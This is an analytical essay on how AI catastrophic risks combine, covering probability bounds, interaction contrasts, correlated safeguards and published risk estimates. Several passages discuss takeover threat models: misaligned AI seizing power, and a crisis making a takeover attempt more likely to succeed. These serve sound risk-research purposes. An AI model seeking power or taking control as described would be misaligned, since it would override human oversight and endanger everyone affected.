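# Modelling AI Risks That Are Worse in Combination Than Apart

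## What it means for a combined risk to exceed the sum of its parts

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that building or using AI leads to harm on a very large scale. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad, and describes five routes, or causal paths, by which AI could lead to catastrophe. An AI system with general abilities and goals at odds with human values could take power. A person or group in control of an obedient system could use it to dominate everyone else. A state could start a war to stop a rival from building AI with general abilities first. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse. Or people under competitive pressure could gradually hand decisions over to AI until they lose control.

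The routes may interact, in which case assessing them one at a time may leave something out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, predicts that most real cases will mix them. Misuse can corrupt a system's training and leave it misaligned, and economic pressure can make misalignment worse by rewarding rushed deployment. People usually describe this worry by saying that the whole risk is greater than the sum of its parts, but the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

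### Adding up the chances of several events

Suppose that misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that loss of control over AI systems also has a 10% chance. Each figure is a marginal probability, the probability of one event whether or not the other happens. The joint probability is the probability that both happen, and the conditional probability is the probability of one event given that the other has happened. The joint probability equals the marginal probability of the first event times the conditional probability of the second given the first. If the second event's conditional probability is the same as its marginal probability, the events are independent, and the joint probability here would be 10% of 10%, or 1%. Otherwise they are dependent. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, an online engineering textbook, warns that dependence means only that the probability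 of one event changes when the other has happened, and that the second event need not follow from the first.

To get the chance of at least one catastrophe, add the two marginal probabilities and subtract the joint one, since the sum counts the cases with both events twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The probability that at least one of the two events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, 20%, because the joint probability cannot be negative. It also cannot be less than the larger of the two probabilities, 10%, because the joint probability cannot exceed the smaller one. The same limits hold for any number of events. If five routes each have a 2% chance, the probability of at least one happening is between 2% and 10%, and it is 9.6% if they are independent. It equals the sum only when no two of the events can happen together.

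*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the EA Forum, contrasts two models of AI risk. In Joseph Carlsmith's model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, six conditions must all hold, so the total probability is at most that of the least likely condition. In Nate Soares's model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the total is at least the probability of the most likely one. The entry treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might need two conditions together, or a third by itself.

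The total therefore cannot exceed the sum, however strongly the routes affect one another, partly because marginal probabilities already include the effects of other events. Suppose a major misuse incident has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of losing control of AI systems from 5% to 30%. The marginal probability of losing control is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%, which is 7.5%. A forecaster who pictures a world without the incident and answers 5% has left out the interaction that the 7.5% includes. Either number might be described as "the risk from loss of control", and readers of a published list can seldom tell which one they are seeing.

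### The interaction contrast

The claim makes sense once it compares situations instead of events. Take two factors, each of which can be present or absent, and neither of which is itself a catastrophe: say, widespread attempts to misuse AI, and AI systems that their developers cannot reliably control. There are four combinations, and each has its own risk of catastrophe. Write R00 for the risk with neither factor, R10 and R01 for the risk with only one of them, and R11 for the risk with both. The question is whether the two factors together raise the risk by more than the sum of what each adds alone:

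(R11 − R00) − [(R10 − R00) + (R01 − R00)] = R11 − R10 − R01 + R00

The expression on the right is the interaction contrast, a term from epidemiology. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) call it the "standard interaction contrast" in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*. The factors are superadditive when it is positive and subadditive when it is negative.

Here is a case with made-up figures.

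| | Systems under control | Systems hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse rare | 1% | 4% |
| Misuse widespread | 3% | 12% |

The background risk is 1%. Widespread misuse alone raises it to 3%, and poor control alone raises it to 4%. With both, the risk is 12%, rather than the 6% it would be if the two effects added. The contrast is therefore 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 percentage points, so half of the 12% risk arises only because the two factors occur together.

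However, the factors in the same table do not interact on the multiplicative scale, where the test is whether the combined risk ratio exceeds the product of the separate ones. Widespread misuse multiplies the background risk by 3, poor control multiplies it by 4, and the two together multiply it by 12, which is exactly 3 times 4.

Epidemiologists have argued over this since the 1970s, often using lung cancer as the example. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) introduces the subject with data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for exposed non-smokers, 0.95% for unexposed smokers and 4.5% for exposed smokers. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, with an interaction contrast of 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk that exposed smokers face. But it is negative on the multiplicative scale,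 because the combined risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios.

This applies beyond the asbestos data. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two AI risks "interact" without specifying the scale therefore means little more than that both matter.

### Why decisions about absolute risk use addition

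A government facing the risks in the invented table could pay to bring AI systems under control. If misuse is rare, this would cut the risk from 4% to 1%, or by 3 percentage points. If misuse is widespread, it would cut the risk from 12% to 3%, or by 9 points. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the money does three times as much good when misuse is widespread. The difference between the two reductions is 6 points, which is the interaction contrast again. A positive contrast means that removing one factor lowers the risk by more points when the other is present.

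VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with a drug that is in short supply. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. A hundred doses produce three extra cures in the first group and five in the second, but the ratio of cure rates is higher in the first (2.5 against 2.25), so choosing patients by ratio would cure fewer people. In the lung cancer data, clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among nonsmokers. Cutting risk by one percentage point saves the same number of lives whatever the starting risk, and the same holds for a catastrophe of a given size.

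VanderWeele and Knol explain why some researchers prefer the multiplicative scale. Standard statistical software produces ratio measures with no extra work. Ratios may also vary less from one population to another. In a collection of 125 meta-analyses, 47% had significant variation between studies when researchers measured effects as risk differences, against 35% for odds ratios, though VanderWeele and Knol suspect that some of this gap reflects statistical power. They recommend reporting both scales, but few researchers did. In a sample of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% examined interaction in some form and only one gave an additive measure. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) find that more recent work favours the additive scale, partly because of its relevance to public health and prevention.

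Ratios are useful for estimation. If a factor tends to multiply risk by about the same amount everywhere, one can measure the ratio in one setting, apply it in another, and then convert to absolute risk. People often think about AI risk in multipliers, as when someone guesses that an arms race would double the danger. Multiplying risks this way implies superadditivity. If one factor multiplies the background risk R00 by a, another multiplies it by b, and the two together multiply it by a × b, then the interaction contrast equals R00 × (a − 1) × (b − 1), which is positive whenever both multipliers are above one. In the table it is 1% × 2 × 3, or 6 percentage points. This result doesn't require a special mechanism linking misuse to loss of control, but it is harder to determine whether the multipliers are right.

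A positive product term in an equation does not establish that a combined risk exceeds the sum of its parts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as pathways that are neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent. They sketch a score for each pathway as an S-shaped function of several variables, with extra terms for pairs of variables, and caution that a positive coefficient on a pair does not guarantee a positive interaction in the score itself. They give no numbers, but as an illustration, if the score is read as a probability, the background risk might be 50%, rising to 80% with either factor alone and 96% with both. The corresponding odds are 1, 4 and 24. If the function is logistic, the coefficient is positive because 24 is more than 4 times 4. Yet the interaction contrast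 in the probabilities is 96 − 80 − 80 + 50, or −14 points, because either factor alone leaves too little room below 100% for the other to add as much as it would by itself.

A further difficulty with the definition is that the factors may not cause the difference it measures. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour because of a gene associated with that colour. Doctors could use hair colour to choose patients, but dyeing someone's hair would not make the drug work better. Similarly, AI accidents might do more damage in countries with weak regulators only because those countries are also poorer. The contrast would still help to show where accidents are most dangerous, but not that stronger regulators would help. To show that, all four risks have to be what would happen if someone actually changed the factors.

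The other difficulty is the number of risks to estimate. Two factors need four estimates, three need eight, and the five routes of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would need 32. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the additive measure to any number of factors, provided none of them is protective. The arithmetic carries over easily to AI, but the data do not exist. Epidemiologists can estimate these risks by counting patients, whereas we have only one world in which to observe AI catastrophes.

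### Combinations that are less than the sum

Interactions can be negative, and two independent routes to catastrophe should produce a mildly negative one. Suppose there is no background risk and each of two factors opens an independent route with a 10% chance of catastrophe. With both present the risk is 19%, so the contrast is minus 1 point, because adding the separate risks counts twice the 1% chance that both routes would end in catastrophe. This overlap hardly matters when the separate risks are small, but it matters a great deal when they are large. Superadditivity is impossible if the separate risks add up to 100% or more, as they do when either factor alone takes the risk from zero to 60%.

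The overlap also affects how to divide money between risks. The chance of surviving two independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. With two risks of 50%, removing one raises survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other raises it to 100%, so the second removal adds twice as much as the first. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths study problems of this kind and accept that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. With two risks of 10%, the first removal adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 10.

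There may also be negative interactions specific to AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making a system do what people intend plausibly also make it more useful to people with bad intentions, so reducing the risk of misalignment may increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this tradeoff is avoidable in principle. Where it holds, a would-be tyrant gets less out of a system that does not obey, so the two problems together could be less dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. In their paper on racing, they add that the two risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more probable.

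Anti-correlation between two routes raises the chance that at least one happens. If each has a 10% chance and they can never both happen, the chance of at least one is 20%, the highest value possible.

### Dependent routes and dependent barriers

If the probability of each route to catastrophe is fixed, stronger positive dependence between the routes lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. Two routes of 10% each give a 19% chance if they are independent, but only 10% if they always coincide. This is partly why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument relies on independence. They hold that their five routes rest on substantially different assumptions, so that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, and that having several routes therefore raises the total risk.

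The opposite is true for barriers. A barrier is a safeguard that must fail before an initiating event can become a disaster, such as a test before release or a monitor that can halt a system. Suppose two barriers guard against the same disaster and each fails 10% of the time. Both fail in 1% of cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% if they always coincide, in which case the second barrier adds no protection.

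Engineers distinguish between series and parallel systems. A chain is a series system because it fails if any link breaks. Two chains that can each carry the full load form a parallel system, which fails only if both break. Positive dependence makes a series system less likely to fail and a parallel system more likely to fail, as TU Delft explains. Huseby and Dahl prove this in *STK3405*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Oslo, for components that are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes a series system look less reliable than it is and a parallel system look more reliable than it is. For a system that mixes the two, they conclude that the direction of the error can't be known in general.

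AI catastrophe is a mixed system of this sort, with several routes and several barriers on each. A small example shows how much can depend on the pattern. It has two routes, each blocked by a test before release and a monitor afterwards. Each of the four barriers fails 10% of the time, and catastrophe follows if both barriers on either route fail.

| Which failures coincide | Chance of catastrophe |
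|---|---|
| None: all four barriers fail independently | 2.0% |
| The test on one route and the test on the other, and likewise the monitors | 1% |
| All four barriers | 10% |
| The test and the monitor on the same route, with the routes independent | 19% |

The marginal probabilities are the same in every row, but the highest result is 19 times the lowest. Knowing that AI failures are "correlated" is therefore not enough by itself to justify raising or lowering an estimate. The right adjustment depends on whether the common cause links different routes to each other or links barriers on the same route.

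### When losses add and when they do not

So far we have treated a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't. The other way to define "more than the sum" is to compare amounts of harm, such as deaths or money lost. The expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, even when the parts depend on each other. Suppose two AI disasters each have a 10% chance of happening and would each kill one million people, and that two million die if both happen. The expected death toll is 200,000 whether the disasters are independent, always coincide, or never coincide.

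Dependence changes the chance of the worst outcome. Two million deaths have a probability of 1% if the disasters are independent and 10% if they always coincide. That may matter far more than the average to a bank, an insurer or anyone else who has to survive a bad year. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024), a mathematical paper on combined losses, gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% probability of default and with correlations below 0.1. In the worst case consistent with those figures, the loss that a lender should exceed only once in a thousand years is 50 times the level calculated on the assumption that no such extreme event has yet occurred. One therefore cannot infer from weak correlation in ordinary times how losses behave at the extreme, which is the subject of tail dependence.

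The rule about expected values also requires that the losses add. Suppose that the two disasters together would kill five million people instead of two, because the first fills the hospitals and cuts the power needed to respond to the second. If the disasters are independent, there is an 18% chance of exactly one and a 1% chance of both, and the expected toll is 230,000. If they always coincide, it is 500,000. Dependence therefore affects even the average toll, because it changes how often the extra three million die. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that the harms from AI do compound one another.

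## The argument that interacting AI harms are worse together than apart

A threat model describes particular steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In the best-known one, an AI system seeks power and takes it from humans. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes another, in which several AI harms worsen one another until together they cause a catastrophe or amount to one.

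The argument has three premises. The first, HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several ways that it is natural and useful to consider separately. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do in isolation. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction or a permanent dictatorship would.

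Bales starts from a world much like the present one. No single actor dominates it, change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent pursues a goal so insatiably that it would take over the world to achieve it. AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy, the military and research. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, so his conclusions are conditional on them. They exclude the usual takeover story at the outset, so any catastrophe has to grow out of more ordinary harms. But they apply only to the starting point, and Bales later lets power concentrate or pass to AI systems.

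Bales lists seven harms under HARMS: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them need to happen. Accidents could get worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, because a single failure could bring down a whole connected system. This premise has become easier to accept since Bales finished the paper in February 2025, when he could still describe the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary. The other two premises are more contentious.

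### How one harm weakens the response to another

One could argue for INTERACTION one pair of harms at a time. Cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to make AI-designed weapons, and inequality might leave people alienated and more receptive to disinformation. Bales mentions both possibilities but relies on the more general claim that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems, so whatever else goes wrong does more damage.

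Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg give a real example on a smaller scale, which the EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* repeats. A terrorist attack at one airport forced planes to divert to another. The congestion there removed a barrier against collisions, because taxiing planes could no longer use a separate route from planes taking off. Two planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

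Bales describes four ways in which AI could do something similar to a whole society. One is by breaking the social contract. Drawing on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that rising inequality makes more people compete for places in the elite. Those who fail have a reason to overthrow those who succeeded, and they can recruit from a wider population that inequality has alienated. The resulting unrest weakens the state.

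AI harms could also exhaust the capacity to respond. Companies, governments and hospitals have limited staff and money, and what they use on one emergency is unavailable for the next. At its peaks, Covid left the UK health system with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters may also wear people down until they stop trying. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a million coherent submissions written with AI could overwhelm a public agency even if each one followed the rules. Officials would also lose a rough guide to public feeling, since a well-argued letter would no longer show that anyone had put effort into it.

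Another concern is elite inaction. Wealth protects people from many harms. For example, a cyberattack on a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. If AI makes the rich richer, the people with the most power to act may notice the damage least and have the least reason to stop it.

Finally, AI could degrade the information environment. Disinformation leads people to believe false things and distrust reliable sources, while rapid change makes it harder to stay informed, so a society may be unable to agree on what its problems are. In January 2024, AI-generated robocalls imitating Joe Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire just before the presidential primary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite this as a sign that deception is getting cheaper faster than institutions can correct it. The case is good evidence that deception is getting cheaper,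 but weak evidence that institutions can no longer respond. Bales himself notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far.

The support for these four is uneven. Exhaustion is the easiest to believe because Covid recently caused it. The social contract and elite inaction fit together less well, since unrest that can topple a government will probably get its leaders' attention. Both might still hold at different times, if the rich ignore the early damage and react too late.

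### Why a takeover attempt is more likely to succeed in a crisis

CATASTROPHE requires a path from a damaged society to a permanent loss, and Bales gives three. Power could concentrate in a few people, companies or states that use AI to hold on to it. Competition could push institutions to hand decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take back control. Or AI systems could seize power outright, as in the scenario his assumptions ruled out at the start.

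Traditional arguments that AI might take over depend on a system that seeks power strongly enough to risk an attempt and is capable enough to succeed. Sceptics doubt that AI will have either property, and expect people to resist if it does. Bales thinks these doubts are weaker in a society already in crisis. If power is concentrated, AI systems working for powerful actors will start with a lot of it, and may be able to capture much more in one strike. Takeover would then require less capability. It would also be less risky, so a system that seeks power less strongly might attempt it. People in a society with little capacity left would also be slower to recognise the danger, and less able to agree on a response and carry it out.

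The chance of an attempt and its chance of success would therefore both rise, and the chance of a successful takeover is the product of the two. Bales gives no figures, but if each chance were 10% in a healthy society, the chance of takeover would be 1%. If a crisis raised them to 20% and 30%, it would be 6%. The effect on the overall risk depends on how likely the crisis is. If the crisis had a 20% chance of happening, the overall chance of takeover would rise from 1% to 2%. Bales says this is not an independent argument for takeover. Someone who puts the risk at zero in a healthy society could consistently put it at zero in a crisis too.

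### What would have to be measured

Bales states INTERACTION in terms of the amount of harm, but because nobody can know that amount in advance, he assesses expected harm. He is therefore claiming that the interaction contrast is large and positive when measured in expected harm rather than the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose that hackers using AI launch 100 serious attacks a year, that each does $1 billion of damage unless defenders contain it, and that defenders contain 90% of them. The attacks alone cost $10 billion. Disinformation alone costs $5 billion, but it also disrupts the defenders, so that they contain only 80% of any attacks. When both occur, the attacks cost $20 billion and the disinformation $5 billion. The total is $25 billion, compared with $15 billion if the separate harms are simply added, so the contrast is $10 billion. A drop of ten percentage points in containment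 doubles the damage from attacks because good defences let so few attacks through to begin with.

The contrast here is the number of attacks, times the fall in the share contained, times the damage from each attack that gets through. To quantify Bales's mechanism, researchers would need to estimate those three quantities for each of the 21 pairs of his seven harms. The fall in the share contained is the hardest of the three to estimate. Researchers could estimate it from past emergencies, for example by measuring how much worse hospitals treated other patients when Covid filled the wards, but they would have to assume that AI harms work in a similar way.

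It is also unclear what a harm does "in isolation" if it causes other harms. Bales describes a loop in which disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. Finding the effect of disinformation alone requires assuming that unemployment doesn't change. Otherwise the same lost jobs would count twice, under both disinformation and unemployment. Bales warns about double counting but doesn't say how to avoid it.

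Sienicki and Sienicki call the general case compound failure, and they deny that systemic risk must always be nonadditive. Expected values add, so if one measures each loss within the interacting system, the $20 billion from attacks and the $5 billion from disinformation total exactly $25 billion. The sum is wrong only if one uses the $10 billion figure for attacks, which assumes a world without disinformation. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the example and still disagree about whether the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. Sienicki and Sienicki think the danger is that people who assess each risk in isolation will miss how other risks change it.

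They also distinguish failures that spread from failures with a common cause. If several services depend on the same AI model, they may all fail at once without one failure causing another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) report in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a model that misbehaves in one setting, such as by writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in unrelated ones, such as by giving malicious advice. Bales's mechanism applies to such simultaneous failures if they compete for the same emergency services.

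Even if AI harms were much worse together than apart, that would not show that their interaction makes catastrophe more likely. CATASTROPHE requires only that the interacting harms be catastrophic in total, and Bales says in a note that the interactions need not be what makes them catastrophic. All three premises could be true even if one harm, such as an engineered pandemic, would have been catastrophic by itself. Bales concentrates on cases where the interactions do matter, but someone modelling the combined risk would need the stronger premise that the harms would not be catastrophic without the interactions.

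### Gradual damage and thresholds

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related argument that puts more weight on time. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example of an accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust obstructs attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

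Her account also includes a critical threshold, which can produce an interaction even if no harm affects any other. Suppose that society collapses at 100 units of disruption. Two harms of 60 units each would cause a collapse together but not separately, which is the strongest superadditive interaction a pair can have. If each produced 120 units, either would cause a collapse by itself, and the interaction would be negative. Three harms of 40 units each would cause a collapse that no study of pairs could predict, because any two total only 80 units.

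Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and Kasirzadeh leaves its value to later work. She also says that researchers have yet to build models of the feedback between harms and validate them against history and experiments. She answers the objection that the account is too complex to be useful by saying that complexity is an advantage, because it directs attention to monitoring and early warning signs. This is a good reason to collect data, but until someone does, the account is compatible with almost any sequence of bad events.

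Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid shows only that a shock can spread worldwide, and the world recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on distinguishing evidence that failures can spread from evidence that people could never rebuild. The first is much weaker, and even a very long disruption doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

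### Disasters that make later ones less likely

The capacity mechanism can also work in reverse. Bales grants that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other harms, that governments might use AI to become more capable, and that a polycrisis might make people more wary of takeover. In the cyberattack example, suppose an early accident led to rules that raised containment from 90% to 95%. The attacks would cost $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and the contrast between accidents and attacks would be minus $5 billion.

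He sets these effects aside because he is interested in scenarios that go badly wrong, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate. In the case of takeover, he also doubts that a society in crisis would be better off overall, because it would be less able to act on its new wariness. He compares his approach to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail without first proving that it will.

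Looking only at bad outcomes is a sensible way to choose which dangers to study, but it can't establish the average effect. Suppose an early accident leads to good regulation nine times out of ten, preventing 10 units of later harm each time, but leads to paralysis the tenth time and adds 50 units. The bad outcomes alone would suggest a strong harmful interaction, but on average the accident reduces later harm by 4 units. Because Bales assesses INTERACTION by expected harm, the nine good outcomes ought to count.

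The objection has some historical support. Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, though they add that this doesn't show whether safeguards for AI will be adequate. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, intervention works best early, while officials still know little. Lockdowns, for instance, do more good before a disease has spread. A first disaster is therefore most likely to help if it is large enough to alarm governments but small enough to leave them able to act, and if the next one does not follow too soon.

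In Bales's argument for INTERACTION, AI weakens the state, but in his path to catastrophe through concentrated power, it gives autocrats stronger armies and better surveillance. He replies that AI could weaken some states while strengthening others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup that then creates a strong one. Both are possible, but a model would need to treat a state's capacity to control people separately from its capacity to protect them.

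### Where to draw the lines between harms, and how large the effect is

How much of the damage counts as interaction depends on how one divides it up. Someone who treated cyberattacks and disinformation as a single factor, hostile use of AI, would find $25 billion of harm and no interaction. Bales accepts that any harm can be split further, for example by separating Monday's disinformation from Tuesday's. He proposes using the divisions that are natural and useful. That rules out dividing by day, but reasonable people could still draw up different lists.

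The same problem affects the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence and argues that AI may raise all three at once. If AI doubled each factor, the risk would be eight times as high, while adding the separate increases would make it only four times as high. But any formula that multiplies its factors produces a gap like this. The Federation also accepts that the boundary between threat and vulnerability may blur, because weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into a threat. Multiplying the two could then count one weakness twice.

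The best solution is probably to choose factors that a policy could change separately, so that the contrast is useful in practice however the factors are labelled. In the cyberattack example, stopping disinformation would save $5 billion a year without the attacks and $15 billion with them, and a government could use those figures to set a budget.

Nobody has such figures for AI. Bales claims only that his model is plausible enough to deserve further study, and he says he hasn't shown that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not. He doesn't estimate how much worse the harms would be in combination, so someone who accepted all three premises still wouldn't know whether to raise an estimate of AI risk by a tenth or multiply it by ten.

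## Published estimates of AI catastrophe and what they say about combinations

To adjust an estimate of AI risk for interactions, a modeller has to know whether the estimate already includes them. Many estimates have been published, but they rarely make this clear. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of such estimates in 2020, warns that it is often hard to be sure what someone is estimating and which conditions they assume. He adds that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's.

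### A survey that rated 24 risks separately

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 risks from an existing taxonomy, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

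For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, covered, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave two sets of estimates, one assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI, and one assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

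This is a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the 100 million deaths that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They also accept that different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts could therefore have had very different events in mind when they called two risks catastrophic.

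These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no new safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

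The chance that at least one of the five becomes catastrophic could be from 21.5% to 89.9%. It is 21.5% if the other four catastrophes happen only alongside the most likely one, and 89.9% if no two happen together. If all five are independent, it is 1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872), or 63%.

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against inferring from the 18 risks that at least one catastrophe is very likely. They did not assess the joint probability, and they say catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. Positive correlation would put the probability of at least one catastrophe from the five risks below 63%, but their data can't show how far below.

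The uncertainty is even wider for all 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance, that would be consistent with a 10% chance that all 18 catastrophes happen and a 90% chance that none does, but also with at least one being certain to happen. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases. A government would plan for a rare and total breakdown in the first case, and for regular disasters of a more manageable size in the second.

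The 63% also combines ratings from panels that never considered the five risks as a set, so it is not the experts' opinion. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so every risk had a different panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialism, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If each panel overestimated its own risk, the combined figure would include all of those errors.

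### What the two scenarios imply about dependence

The study gives one numerical hint about dependence: new safeguards lowered every risk, so uncertainty about whether they will be adopted makes the risks correlated. With safeguards, the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. If the safeguards have a 50% chance of being adopted, and the two risks are independent both with and without them, the chance of both catastrophes is 2.6%, compared with 2.4% from multiplying the average probabilities. This source of dependence is weak, and any strong correlation would have to come from something else.

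Saeri and colleagues suggest a link between competitive dynamics and governance failure. The experts held two groups mainly responsible for preventing harm: the developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Competition penalises a developer that slows down to be careful, and gives developers a reason to press for weaker regulation. The two groups may therefore weaken together instead of compensating for each other. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers, and such dependence raises the chance of disaster. But the experts rated the two risks separately, and nobody asked them how likely one was given the other.

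### One event under several labels

Some of the apparent correlation may be double counting. Suppose a company under competitive pressure releases a model too early, criminals use its hacking skills to write malware, and the outbreak costs $150 billion. An expert could reasonably count this as a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, under dangerous capabilities, and under weapons and cyberattacks. If three panels each gave it a 5% chance, adding their answers would turn a 5% risk into 15%. Treating the answers as independent would still give 14%.

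Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the risk categories overlap. The category of weapons and cyberattacks covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while dangerous capabilities covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They write that an AI system that helped someone synthesise a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both. The taxonomy's creators had assigned each documented risk to the most relevant category without claiming that the categories were mutually exclusive. That is a sensible way to organise a catalogue, but once every category has a probability, adding the probabilities can count the same event twice.

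Competitive dynamics raises a further problem because it is a contributing factor, not a type of disaster. The definition the experts saw describes a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. A race doesn't cause deaths by itself, so a catastrophe from competitive dynamics will usually also come from something else on the list. Governance failure has the same problem.

Overlap between the categories has a large effect on the total. If every catastrophe from competitive dynamics also counts under one of the other four categories, and those four are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 56%. If every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks also counts as one from dangerous capabilities, it falls to 44%. All three calculations assume independence and differ only in which categories overlap.

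Both double counting and correlation lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, but they imply different amounts of harm. Two catastrophes that happen together may do twice the damage, or more if they interact as Bales expects, whereas one catastrophe with two labels does its damage once. If researchers asked the panels how often catastrophes in two overlapping categories coincide, they would get a high figure and could easily mistake it for evidence of an interaction. It would be safer to ask about events that observers could count, such as a year in which cyberattacks cost more than $100 billion, and then ask separately what contributed to them.

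### Ord's table and his total of one in six

The table of existential risks in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is probably the best known. It gives his personal estimates for the next hundred years, which Aird reproduces in his database.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
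| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

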